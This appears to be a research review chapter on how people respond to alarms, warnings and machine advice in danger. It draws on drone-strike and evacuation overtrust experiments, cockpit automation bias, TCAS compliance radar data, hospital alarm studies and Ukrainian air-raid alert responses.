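People may also hesitate because they would rather let harm happen than cause it, a preference psychologists call omission bias. In *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990), Ritov and Baron asked people to imagine a flu that would kill 10 in every 10,000 unvaccinated children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would itself kill some children. Any vaccine that killed fewer than 10 in 10,000 would have reduced total deaths, but many people insisted on a much lower risk.

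Researchers disagree about how common this bias is. Connolly and Reb argued in 2003 that flaws in the earlier questions had exaggerated it, and they found little sign of it using their own questions.

Omission bias would raise how likely an alarm must be to be right before people respond to it. If people in the running example count harm caused by their own action double, this threshold rises from about 5% to about 9%. They would have to count that harm nearly four times as heavily before ignoring an alarm that was right 16% of the time. A moderate omission bias should therefore change few decisions when a miss is much worse than a needless response. It matters more when the two harms are similar, as when an emergency stop could itself injure someone.

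Omission bias favours inaction, which means letting a machine run if it carries on when nobody responds, and leaving the prompt unanswered if it waits for approval, because approving a harmful action is itself an action.

The alarm experiments suggest that an alarm can outweigh this bias. The students in the simulated chemical plant accepted needless repairs more readily than missed faults, although both lost them the same number of points. An alarm may make responding seem normal, so that ignoring it feels like the choice that needs justifying. But needless repairs harmed nobody, so the experiment did not test whether people would risk hurting someone to prevent a greater harm.

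### Marshall's riflemen

The best-known claim about people failing to act in real danger comes from S. L. A. Marshall, a US Army historian. In *Men Against Fire* (1947), he wrote that on average no more than about 15% of American infantrymen fired at the enemy during a Second World War battle, and only about 25% did so in the best units. Marshall said he learned this from group interviews with about 400 infantry companies soon after they had fought. He blamed fear and a deep resistance to killing that the men did not recognise in themselves.

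Historians have found little evidence for these figures. In *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire* (1988), Roger Spiller reported that Marshall's surviving notebooks contained no sign of the statistics needed to support the figures. An officer who accompanied Marshall to many interviews could not remember him asking who had fired. Marshall also claimed more interviews than he could plausibly have held. Spiller concluded that the systematic data behind the figures had probably never existed. The historian Robert Engen later studied questionnaires completed by Canadian infantry officers during the same war and found no general failure to fire, and some officers complained that their men fired too much.

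This does not show that every soldier fired, and some no doubt froze or chose not to kill. But even an accurate count of who fired would not have explained why the others didn't. A rifleman might have had no visible target, or he might have been saving ammunition or trying not to give away his position.

Some evidence suggests that police officers hold back in real confrontations. *Shoot or Don't Shoot?* cites a study of Norwegian officers who tended not to fire until someone attacked them. Waiting can be dangerous. In an experiment that the same paper cites, suspects took an average of 360 milliseconds to raise a gun and fire, while officers already aiming at them took 380 milliseconds to shoot back.

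The officers' restraint may be consistent with the shooting experiments. In Hashemi's task, participants received one shock for either shooting someone holding a phone or failing to shoot someone holding a gun. Because the penalties were equal, they should have shot whenever a gun was more likely than a phone. An officer who shoots an unarmed person may kill them, so it makes sense to wait for stronger evidence. Training and the law may also require this.

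### From the shooting task to the stop button

In these experiments, the threat of a shock makes people slightly faster and sometimes less accurate when they know which signal to expect and have a simple response ready. This gives little support to the idea that mild danger makes people slow to act. The result is most relevant to emergency stops with an obvious trigger, such as a worker stepping into the path of a robot. A supervisor who has decided in advance to stop the robot in that situation should be able to do so while frightened, but might sometimes stop it needlessly.

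Klaassen's results are more relevant when stopping is also risky, such as when a pilot must choose between continuing a takeoff and abandoning it. They suggest that fear mainly pushes people towards whichever option seems safer, and more weakly towards doing nothing. If so, people who fear the machine more than the consequences of stopping it would halt it sooner as the danger grows.

None of the experiments tested this directly. The participants faced danger themselves, whereas someone supervising a machine is often safe while other people, property or data are at risk. Most of the experiments repeated the same simple choice dozens of times, so people had little need to work out what was happening or what the button did. None of them had a machine carry out an action that participants could halt. In the stop-signal task, people stop their own movement, and in simulated drone strikes, a machine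 gives advice but a person still decides whether to attack.

A direct test would need two machines, one that carries on unless someone stops it and one that waits unless someone approves its action. Researchers would vary the level of threat and whether the machine's action or its interruption was more likely to cause harm. If danger suppresses movement, people under greater threat should stop the first machine less often and approve the second machine's action less often, whichever choice is safer. If people mainly avoid danger, they should stop or approve more often when doing so reduces the risk.

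## Simulated emergencies with a machine's warning or advice

Some researchers have staged emergencies in which a machine gives a warning or recommends a course of action. The shock experiments involved no such machine, and most participants in the alarm experiments faced no emergency. In the staged emergencies, people had to decide whether to fire on a building, respond to a nuclear attack, follow a robot through smoke or shut down an aircraft engine. The machine was wrong or no better than chance in most of these simulations, so the researchers could see how often people overrode it when they should have.

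### Random advice about whether to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to choose targets for a simulated military drone. The researchers first showed participants pictures of children and of the damage a drone strike does, and told them that sparing enemies would also lead to civilian deaths. On each of 12 flights, participants saw eight aerial pictures of buildings for 650 milliseconds each, four marked with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its answer, participants answered again, and then they fired a missile or withdrew.

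The robot told participants that it could make mistakes, but it could not process the pictures at all and disagreed with participants on half the flights at random. The first experiment used 135 students and a humanlike robot, either in the room or projected on a screen. The second used 423 people online and three on-screen robots.

| | Students | Online participants |
|---|---:|---:|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
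| Answers changed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Strike decisions that went against the first answer after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Answers that were right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot agreed, participants changed their answer at most about 2% of the time. Its appearance mattered little. People deferred to a projected robot as often as to one in the room, and a machine that showed its answers in a text box was nearly as persuasive as one that talked.

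Participants were influenced more by advice to spare a target than by advice to strike it. If a participant first answered "enemy" and the robot disagreed, the robot was in effect advising them to withdraw. In the researchers' statistical models, the odds that the final decision went against the first answer were about 2.1 times as high after "enemy" as after "civilian" among students, and about 2.3 times as high among online participants. If both kinds of advice were equally common, students would have followed very roughly 70% of the advice to spare and 53% of the advice to strike.

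Holbrook and colleagues see this as a sign that participants were reluctant to kill, even in a simulation. But firing was also the only choice that required them to do something, so a general reluctance to act could have produced the same difference. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a version of the task in which the missile launches unless the participant calls it off. Whatever the reason for their reluctance, participants still followed about half of the random advice to strike.

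Participants had some reason to follow the robot, because they never learned whether an answer had been right. Those in the second experiment rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, and someone who believes that should usually give way. Their only clue to the robot's accuracy was how often it disagreed with them. A robot that was right 90% of the time would disagree with a typical student on about four flights in 12. This one disagreed on six, and the difference is hard to notice. The people who gave way had also been less sure of their first answers. Their confidence averaged about 50 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who held firm. The experiments therefore mainly show that people assume an unfamiliar machine is competent when they are unsure themselves.

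They say little about time pressure. The pictures went by quickly, but participants could take as long as they liked over their decisions.

### Fifteen minutes to answer a missile warning

Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt built the Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual-reality simulation in which the player is the president of the United States. D'Agostino (2022), in *A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons*, describes how an alarm sounds and an officer takes the president to a secure room, where a clock starts counting down from 15 minutes. The president has to decide in that time whether to launch ground-based missiles before the incoming ones destroy them.

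Weiner and Kütt collected their data from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington between September and December 2021, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security (SGS). They ran one experiment and two controlled observations. IFSH's *Virtual Reality Project "Nuclear Biscuit" on Capitol Hill* reports that they also showed the simulation to more than 30 senior congressional staff, but those sessions were demonstrations.

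Kütt said in *'15 minutes to save the world'*, a press article that ISPR reposted, that most participants chose to escalate and very few decided not to respond. The public description of the researchers' data (Weiner and Kütt, 2025, in *Nuclear Biscuit*) lists session and interview transcripts but gives no totals, so it does not show how large that majority was.

Participants had doubts, but few refused. Weiner said in the same article that they wished they knew more or felt something was unclear, but also felt pressure to decide anyway. Her remark does not show whether they doubted the missiles were real or were unsure about something else, such as what each response would lead to.

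In the earlier example, responding made sense even when the alarm was probably false, because ignoring a real danger was so much worse. Here, responding to a false alarm may be worse than ignoring a real one, because it would start a nuclear war, while a counter-strike against a real attack cannot stop missiles already on their way. If a needless launch is 20 times as bad as losing the ground-based missiles, the president should launch only when the warning is more than 95% likely to be true. Someone who feels that something is unclear is unlikely to be that sure. In a Princeton SGS seminar abstract, Weiner and Kütt conclude that their results cast doubt on whether any president would decide rationally under such an attack.

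But the simulation also pushed people towards launching. It gave them three responses to choose from and a deadline. Their job was to choose how to respond, whereas Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who received a missile warning in 1983, had to judge whether it was genuine. Someone who puts on a headset to experience a nuclear crisis will also expect the missiles to be real within the story. The session ended when an aide displayed the launch codes, so participants who chose a strike did not have to watch its consequences.

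### Following a robot out of a building

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, put participants through a simulated emergency. Each participant first followed a guide robot in an ordinary task, and for half of them the robot guided badly. A few minutes later, a fire alarm went off and artificial smoke appeared. Participants could go where the robot directed them or leave the way they had come in.

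All 26 participants followed the robot, including those who had just seen it perform poorly. In smaller follow-up studies, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most participants still did not leave the way they had come in.

Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, said in the World Economic Forum's *Would you trust a robot to save your life?* (2016) that the team had set out to learn whether people would trust rescue robots at all. He now thought it might be more important to ask how to stop people from trusting them too much. In a later talk, *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies* (2024), he drew the same conclusion from further work on evacuations.

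Some of this trust was reasonable, because the participants did not know where the fire was and a robot that seemed to belong to the building might have had that information. Trust was less reasonable for people who had watched the robot make mistakes, and even less so for those it sent towards a dark room. Everyone in the main experiment experienced the alarm and the smoke, so the study cannot show whether the emergency made people more likely to follow the robot than they would have been without one.

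The study also provides little evidence about hesitation. The participants chose between two actions, leaving by the familiar route or following the robot, so they were still acting when they failed to override the robot.

### A false fire message in the cockpit

In the 1990s, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues tested whether airline pilots, who are trained for emergencies and know their instruments, would do better. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Before the flights, the researchers reminded the pilots that an engine fire has five indicators besides the message on the central warning display. During the flight, that display showed a false fire message.

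Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Aviation Today does not give the number of pilots.

The pilots' memories may explain part of this contradiction. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly scenarios in which the automation failed to report an event or gave a false cue. They report that when the pilots later described their decisions, they were likely to "remember" expected signs that had not been there. A pilot who wrongly recalls a second sign of fire can sincerely believe they followed their own rule. Interviews after an emergency are therefore poor evidence of what a person checked at the time.

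The pilots' questionnaire answers also count against the most obvious defence of their actions, that a fire can destroy an aircraft while most airliners can fly with one engine off. The pilots themselves did not think it sensible to act on every fire message, and a glance at the other indicators in front of them would have delayed the response very little.

Telling some pilots that they would be accountable for their performance made no significant difference. However, pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, and *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports the same pattern among students. This may be because careful people are more likely both to check and to feel responsible.

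### Why people follow false prompts

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes experiments with students that help to explain the pilots' behaviour. In one, 80 students flew eight simulated flights. They steered with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed buttons when a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marker on the map. Half had a computer aid that told them when to press. They knew that the aid, unlike the gauges and map, was not always right.

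The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of these, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.2 of the same six, or 3%. The aid also gave six false prompts, and the students obeyed an average of 3.9 of them, or 65%.

Even so, the aid helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. But the students with the aid would have scored almost exactly the same by following it every time and never looking at the gauges.

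The students guessed that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when it was actually right about 94% of the time, so a belief that it was nearly perfect does not explain why they did this. Errors were more common among students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map, which suggests that they had stopped treating these as their own job. The students in Manzey and colleagues' simulated chemical plant also stopped checking most alarms when 90% of the alarms were true.

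Skitka then tried several remedies with another 144 students. Neither kind of error became less common when students worked in pairs, saw the word "Verify" added to each prompt, or were told that they must check every prompt. Teaching students about these errors reduced the number of false prompts they obeyed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but they missed as many unannounced events as before.

People might obey a false prompt because they do not check the other instruments, or because they check and believe the computer anyway. To find out which, Skitka gave 70 students a written story about an aircraft in which the computer indicated a fire in one engine and the gauges showed that the other engine was failing. The students knew how reliable each source was, and they mostly followed the more reliable one, with no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concludes that people obey false prompts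 mainly because they do not check. If so, putting the conflicting reading next to the alarm should help more than reminding people to be careful. However, the students had nothing else to attend to, unlike a pilot with an engine warning.

### Whether people prefer to act

In the cockpit simulations, the false message called for action, while the other instruments mostly indicated that none was needed. The pilots might have shut down the engine because they trusted the computer, or because acting felt better than doing nothing. Skitka used two more written stories to separate these explanations. In each, either the computer recommended stopping a machine while the gauges showed no problem, or the gauges showed a problem and the computer did not.

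In the story about a nuclear reactor, 61 students chose whether to shut it down. They followed the computer about 68% of the time when it recommended a shutdown, and the gauges about 69% of the time when the gauges indicated one, so the source of the warning made almost no difference. Students tended to choose a shutdown when either source called for it, and this preference was stronger when an overheated reactor could release radiation and harm people nearby.

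In the other story, a car had a possible oil problem, and 69 students chose whether to pull over. They leaned towards stopping when the neighbourhood was safe but showed no preference when it was dangerous.

Skitka calls this an action bias, but it may have been good judgement. Suppose the threshold for acting is again about 5% and the initial chance of overheating is 50%. If a computer that is right 80% of the time reports overheating, gauges that are right 90% of the time do not, and the two err independently, the chance of overheating is about 31%. Shutting down is then the right choice, even though the more accurate source indicates no overheating. If the initial chance was 1%, it is now less than 0.5%, and the reactor should keep running. The story gave no base rate, so the students could not do this calculation.

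These results fit those of Klaassen's experiment, in which people mostly moved towards whichever option exposed them to fewer shocks. They also help explain the drone simulation, because withdrawing a drone is cautious, as is stopping a car or a reactor. In each case people leaned towards caution, whether that meant acting or doing nothing, and the warning did not make them passive.

### Failures to override and failures to act

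This table compares what the machine's output called for with what people did. The figures for the drone simulation are the rough estimates for the students.

| Machine's output | What it called for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drone robot advises a strike | Firing a missile | About 53% followed |
| Drone robot advises withdrawal | Not firing | About 70% followed |
| Missile warning | A decision within 15 minutes | Most chose to escalate |
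| Evacuation robot points the way | Taking its route | All 26 followed |
| False fire message | Shutting down an engine | Virtually all did |
| False prompt from the students' aid | Pressing a button | Obeyed 65% of the time |
| Silence from the students' aid | Nothing | 41% of events missed, compared with 3% without the aid |

When a machine signaled that action was needed, people usually acted. They failed to override the machine rather than failing to respond to it. Clear failures to act occurred when the aid was silent. The students missed those events because they were relying on the aid to alert them, not because of fear, and students without an aid almost never missed the same events.

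Few participants seem to have ignored the missile warning or the fire message until it was too late, which is evidence against the idea that danger signals generally make people freeze until the deadline. But these studies recorded what people chose and little about how long they took. A pilot who sat motionless for five seconds and then shut down the engine would count as compliant. The results therefore don't rule out shorter delays, which could still be dangerous in an emergency that allows only seconds.

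None of the simulations tested whether people would stop a machine acting on its own. In that situation, the tendency to follow machines and any tendency to freeze would both lead people to let it continue, so a failure to press the stop button would not show which was responsible.

### Whether it matters that nobody can be hurt

Participants in these studies knew, or could guess, that a mistake would harm no one, so they may have followed the machine because that was easiest. Holbrook and colleagues accept that their task was not particularly stressful and recommend repeating it in more realistic settings with soldiers, police officers or emergency doctors.

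The researchers also argue that their participants took the task seriously, because they said so and were more willing to spare targets than to strike them. The second reason is stronger, since people clicking at random would be unlikely to show that preference. In the online experiment, the participants' assurances are weak evidence because the researchers had already excluded anyone who admitted to not taking the task seriously.

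Participants may know or guess that an emergency is simulated, which casts more doubt on the overall rates than on comparisons between groups. Skitka's students all knew that they were not flying a real aircraft, so that knowledge cannot explain why those with an aid missed so many more events than those without one. Pilots in a simulator, however, expect something to go wrong, which makes a fire message more believable there than on a routine flight. In the evacuation study, anyone who guessed that the smoke was staged may have followed the robot because the experiment seemed to require it.

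Real danger would not necessarily make people more sceptical of a machine's warnings or advice. The New York crew believed a false stall warning despite the danger, and Johnson's volunteers were no better at rejecting wrong advice when the stakes were higher.

Participants' knowledge that nobody can be hurt probably affects their choices most when the real action would be terrible. Shutting down an engine or following a robot to an exit does limited harm in real life too, so a simulation removes little that would deter a person. Launching nuclear missiles would kill enormous numbers of people, but a participant in a headset can choose to launch them without killing anyone. The participants' readiness to escalate is therefore weaker evidence of how a real president would act than the response to the false fire message is of how a real pilot would act.

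## Records from cockpits, control rooms, hospitals and air-raid sirens

Records of pilots, air traffic controllers, nurses and civilians in a war show how people respond to real alarms. Unlike volunteers in a simulation, these people cannot assume that nobody will be hurt. But researchers do not control how often the alarms are true, how busy people are or what else they know, and it is often unclear whether a particular alarm was true.

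### Collision-avoidance instructions in the cockpit

Airliners carry the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates whether a collision is likely. If one is, TCAS gives the pilots a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb", "descend" or "level off". The Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation's *Resolution advisories* (2025) gives the example of an airliner that has to break off its approach and climb because a small aircraft is performing aerobatics below it. Pilots must obey at once, even if a controller has told them to do something else. In most aircraft the pilots have to fly the manoeuvre themselves, so they override the advisory if they do nothing.

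SKYbrary's *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool* (2025) explains that TCAS, the cockpit collision-avoidance system, allows for a short delay by assuming that pilots will start to respond five seconds after an instruction, or two and a half seconds after the instruction changes. They should then change their vertical speed with an acceleration of 0.25 g.

The most detailed recent figures come from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, used a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace. They found 1,256 initial instructions in more than nine million flight hours, or about one every 7,200 hours. They analysed the 1,176 that lasted at least eight seconds, because shorter ones may not give pilots time to respond.

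The results depend heavily on how the researchers scored a response. Under Method A, a pilot was following an instruction if the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed. By this measure, pilots were following 38% of instructions after eight seconds and 55% after twelve. According to SKYbrary's summary of the study, *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, 34% of aircraft were moving in the wrong direction after eight seconds and 17% after twelve.

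Method A probably exaggerates the problem in those last two figures. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 2,000 feet per minute when TCAS tells the crew to climb. If the pilots react in five seconds and pull up as firmly as expected, the aircraft will still be descending at about 550 feet per minute eight seconds after the instruction. Method A can count this as flying the wrong way, although the crew has responded correctly. Four seconds later, the aircraft will be climbing at nearly 1,400 feet per minute, which is enough to count as compliance.

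Method B compares the aircraft's vertical speed with what the pilots could have achieved by then. It counts a response as wrong only if they changed their vertical speed in the wrong direction, which happened in about 1% of cases. After eight seconds, pilots were following 55% of instructions and responding to another 31% in the right direction but too weakly. After twelve seconds, the figures were 54% and 28%. SKYbrary now uses only Method B in its tool for airlines, and IATA, the airlines' trade association, planned to add it to its safety dashboard in 2025.

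This table gives the Method B results after eight seconds.

| Instruction | Number | Followed | Too weak | No response | Wrong direction | Too strong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Climb | 148 | 30% | 41% | 24% | 3% | 3% |
| Descend | 122 | 34% | 35% | 23% | 4% | 4% |
| Level off, mostly while descending | 282 | 69% | 23% | 3% | 0% | 5% |
| Level off, mostly while climbing | 342 | 62% | 32% | 2% | 0% | 4% |

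Pilots were much less likely to follow an instruction to climb or descend than one to level off. Levelling off is a smaller change, and the crew was often about to do it anyway.

### Whether the pilots were slow or unwilling

The crews that had not responded after eight seconds are the most likely to have been hesitating. Among crews told to climb or descend, 63 had not responded by then, and 22 of their instructions ended within the next four seconds. Of the other 41 crews, 36 had still not responded after twelve seconds, four had changed their vertical speed in the wrong direction, and one had begun a weak response. If these crews had just been slow, more of them should have started to respond by then. It looks more as though they had decided not to follow the instruction, although a crew that had missed it, or had frozen for the whole twelve seconds, would look the same on radar.

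Crews delayed more often when the TCAS instruction was to level off. Fourteen crews had not responded after eight seconds, but 11 of them had begun to respond by twelve seconds. Michalski and Drozdowski mention a common view that pilots often wait to level off until they reach the height a controller has assigned them.

A survey by Eurocontrol and IATA examined pilots' reasons, which the radar study did not. *TCAS RA not followed*, a poster about the survey, reports answers from 3,800 pilots in 95 countries. The main reason for not following an instruction, given in 45% of cases, was that the pilots could see the other aircraft. Sight is not always good enough evidence for overriding an instruction, because pilots may be looking at the wrong aircraft and cannot see what the other crew is about to do. In 172 of the 1,084 encounters in the radar study, both aircraft received instructions, so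 a crew that ignored its own could have undermined the other's.

Disobedience seems much rarer in the survey than in the radar data. The poster reports that pilots did not follow 15% of instructions, but *TCAS RA Survey*, a longer summary, reports that 15% of the pilots who had received an instruction had been involved in at least one case where the crew did not follow it. The longer summary is more likely to be right, because about 36% of all respondents had received an instruction and about 5% reported such a case. Some pilots had received several instructions, so the share of instructions not followed was probably below 15%. Pilots who responded weakly may well have remembered complying, which would explain much of the difference from the radar data.

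Neither study shows how many instructions were necessary. TCAS often issues an instruction to level off when two aircraft are approaching each other's height quickly, even though both crews plan to stop 1,000 feet apart. Such an instruction is false in the sense that the aircraft would not have collided, but TCAS has no information about the crews' plans. It is also difficult to judge afterwards whether an instruction was necessary, because a successful response removes the danger that would have shown it was.

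The distances between aircraft give some idea of the possible effects of non-compliance. In close encounters scored with Method A, aircraft that followed an instruction to descend passed an average of 407 feet above or below the other aircraft. Those that did not descend fast enough passed 295 feet away, and the two classed as going the wrong way passed 50 and 69 feet away. Michalski and Drozdowski warn that these cases were too few to support firm conclusions.

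### Controllers' conflict alerts

Air traffic controllers have a separate alarm on the ground, the conflict alert, which warns them that two aircraft may soon come closer than the rules allow. The controller then decides whether to tell one of the pilots to turn, climb or descend.

In the 2009 study *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues tested whether frequent false alerts made US controllers less responsive. They used radar tracks recorded around the time of 497 alerts at five facilities to judge whether each alert was true and whether an aircraft changed course in response. Of these alerts, 47% were false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more missed responses or slower ones.

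*False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), a journal version of the study by Wickens and colleagues, explains this result further. The share of false alerts ranged from 28% to 58% across facilities. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no evidence that the extra unanswered alerts were true. Controllers had also often dealt with a conflict before the alert sounded.

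We would expect this from people who have good evidence of their own. Controllers watch the same aircraft on radar, so they can ignore a false alert without ignoring true ones. More false alerts would lower their overall response rate without reducing their ability to tell true alerts from false ones, which signal detection theory calls sensitivity. Many participants in the laboratory experiments had only the alarm to go on, so they could respond less often to false alarms only by also responding less often to true ones.

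The study is reassuring about these facilities, but with only five to compare, a modest effect could easily have gone unnoticed, particularly since even the worst facility's alerts were true about 42% of the time. In Manzey and colleagues' laboratory study, most of the participants who ignored nearly every alarm had systems that were right only 10% or 30% of the time.

Some controllers have far less reliable systems. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) examined all 315 conflict alerts from a system covering upper airspace in West Africa over 11 months. Expert reviewers judged 313 of them false, leaving two true alerts. If false alerts cause a cry-wolf effect among controllers, it should be easier to find there than in the US, but two true alerts are too few to show whether controllers missed them or responded late.

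### Alarms at the bedside

Hospital monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate, breathing or oxygen level crosses a limit. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* (2021) cites estimates that 86% to 99.5% of these alarms are false, and that nurses in intensive care deal with 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day, or about one every four to ten minutes.

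Researchers often ask whether an alarm was actionable instead of whether it was true. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (2025) cites the international standard, which defines an alarm as actionable if staff should intervene within a certain time to prevent or reverse a decline in the patient's condition. An alarm can therefore be accurate but not actionable, as when a patient's heart rate rises briefly during a bath. According to the same paper, fewer than 23% of alarms in intensive care are actionable.

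In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time in a children's hospital* (2015), Christopher Bonafide and his colleagues used video to study how 36 nurses at a US children's hospital responded to alarms. They observed the nurses for 210 hours and recorded 5,070 alarms. They counted an alarm as actionable if it correctly identified the patient's condition and warranted treatment or a consultation. By this standard, 87% of the clinical alarms in intensive care and 99% of those on an ordinary ward were not actionable.

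The researchers then measured how long nurses took to respond when no clinician was in the room. They grouped alarms by how many non-actionable alarms the same patient had set off in the previous two hours: up to 29, 30 to 79, or 80 or more. Nurses took longer to respond when there had been more of these alarms. This is consistent with a cry-wolf effect, but Bonafide and colleagues noted that other factors, such as workload, could also affect response times.

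Their larger study, *Video Analysis of Factors Associated With Response Time to Physiologic Monitor Alarms in a Children's Hospital* (2017), took several such factors into account. It covered 38 nurses, 100 children and 11,745 alarms, only 50 of which were actionable. The typical response took about ten minutes. This time, the number of non-actionable alarms a nurse had met in the previous two hours was not associated with the response time, whereas several other factors were:

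| Situation | Response time | Comparison |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alarm for a life-threatening heart rhythm | 1.2 minutes | 10.4 minutes for other alarms |
| Nurse caring for only one patient | 3.5 minutes | 10.6 minutes for nurses with more patients |
| Patient had needed treatment after an earlier alarm | 5.5 minutes | 10.7 minutes for other patients |
| Family not at the bedside | 6.3 minutes | 11.7 minutes with family present |
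| Second hour of the shift | 6.1 minutes | 14.1 minutes in the eighth hour |

Most of these differences suggest that nurses were deciding where their attention was needed most. They were faster when the alarm indicated greater danger, when the patient had needed help before, and when no relative was there to call for help. A ten-minute delay is long, but it may do little harm when fewer than one alarm in 200 requires any action. The increase in delays over the shift is harder to justify, since the patients were presumably in no less danger by the eighth hour. Tiredness, a growing workload and the cumulative effect of the shift's alarms could each explain it.

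The much faster response to life-threatening rhythms is also evidence against the idea that signals of danger make people hesitate. But the danger was to the patient, and nurses are well practised at responding to a heart that may have stopped.

The effect of family members seems to differ between hospitals. *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (2017) used cameras that took a picture every five seconds in a neonatal intensive care unit. Nurses were already in the room for 35% of critical alarms, probably because their care had set off many of these. A significant number of the nurses said they responded faster when parents were in the room. They may have wanted to reassure the parents. The researchers did not use the pictures to measure whether responses were faster.

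Nurses can look careless because of how researchers define a good response to an alarm. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* (2021) classed 58% of intensive care nurses' responses as ineffective, including silencing an alarm without investigating its cause, ignoring it, and responding late. These responses counted as ineffective whether or not the patient needed help, so ignoring an alarm from a loose sensor would count too. After the nurses received a manual on managing alarms, the share of effective responses rose from 39% to 47%.

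### Doctors' responses to prescribing alerts

When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, the software may warn about an allergy, a dangerous combination with another drug or an unsuitable dose. In many hospitals, the software holds the order until the doctor cancels it, changes it or overrides the alert. A doctor who does nothing in effect complies with the alert, so freezing or failing to notice it cannot explain a high override rate.

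Doctors often override alerts in computerized order-entry systems. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly et al., 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which average override rates ranged from 46% to 96% and reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of overrides appropriate. These ranges probably reflect differences in software, alert types and reviewers' standards, as well as differences between doctors.

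*Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji et al., 2018) reports that staff at one US hospital overrode about 73% of alerts, and that about 60% of those overrides were appropriate. Out of every 100 alerts, staff rightly overrode about 44, wrongly overrode about 29 and accepted about 27. Even if all the accepted alerts were justified, staff acted on fewer than half of the alerts that deserved a response.

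Some of these mistakes were probably harmful. In *Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides in the intensive care unit*, Wong and colleagues (2018) reviewed 2,448 overridden alerts and judged 82% of the overrides appropriate. Actual or potential harm from a drug was about six times as common after an inappropriate override as after an appropriate one. The comparison is not entirely independent, because features that make an override seem unwise, such as failing kidneys, also make harm more likely.

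As explained earlier, a figure like 82% does not by itself show that doctors can tell good alerts from bad ones.

### Air-raid alerts in Ukraine

Members of the public rarely have a controller's radar screen or a pilot's training, so they may have to rely almost entirely on the alarm. Responding can also disrupt their lives far more than walking to a patient's bedside disrupts a nurse's work.

Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, measured how people moved after 3,256 air-raid alerts between March and September 2022. They used anonymous location data from about 17 million phones, roughly 60% of those in the country, and compared the ten minutes before each alert with the half hour after it. They found no sign that people had begun to move in anticipation, but the distance people moved rose sharply within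 minutes of an alert.

This rapid movement is some of the best evidence that people do not generally freeze when a warning is real and their own lives are at risk. The figures are averages, so some people may not have moved, and minute-by-minute data are too coarse to show a pause of a few seconds. People also responded more strongly where the danger probably seemed greater. The response was about half as strong 275 kilometres further from the front line.

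The response was strong from March to June but much weaker from July to September. The data gave little support to two explanations that Van Dijcke and colleagues considered. The first was that people had stopped running because they had found underground shelters nearby, but the phones' altitude fell after alerts in the early months and hardly changed in the later ones. The second was that people were sheltering at home behind two walls, as the government advised, but the decline in response was almost identical among people who were away from home and among those who were travelling throughout the alert.

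Van Dijcke and colleagues attribute the declining response to alert fatigue, meaning that people grow weary of responding whether or not the alerts are true. They base this on two findings. The response declined more where people had recently spent more time under alert, and it declined similarly whether more or fewer of the recent local alerts had been false, measured over periods of 3, 7 and 14 days. If the cause had been a cry-wolf effect, in which people lose confidence because no attack follows, the response should have faded less where more of the alerts had been right.

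The test does not rule out a cry-wolf effect. One group had more false alerts than the median and the other had fewer, but if most alerts in both groups were false, both had reason to doubt them. People may also judge alerts by what they hear from the whole country, or by months of experience instead of the past two weeks.

The weaker response was not necessarily a failure of attention, either. Half of the alerts lasted about an hour or more. Someone who sheltered through two such alerts a day would lose at least 14 hours a week of work, sleep or time with their family. People might accept this for a few weeks but not indefinitely, just as the earlier cost threshold rises when a needless response becomes more burdensome. The researchers also found that the response was about 50% stronger on days when the government had given a special nationwide warning based on credible intelligence, so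 people could still respond when they had more reason to believe the danger was serious.

Van Dijcke and colleagues estimate that people's responses to the alerts prevented between 1,269 and 1,617 civilian casualties, equal to 35% to 45% of the casualties recorded. That is about 26% to 31% of the casualties that would have occurred if nobody had responded. If people had kept responding as strongly as they did at first, another 8% to 15% of the recorded casualties might have been avoided.

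These estimates depend on the finding that, in the early months, more movement after an alert was associated with fewer casualties. If people moved more in places that were safer for other reasons, the estimates are too high. They also leave out the downsides of sheltering, so they do not show that people would have been better off responding to every alert.

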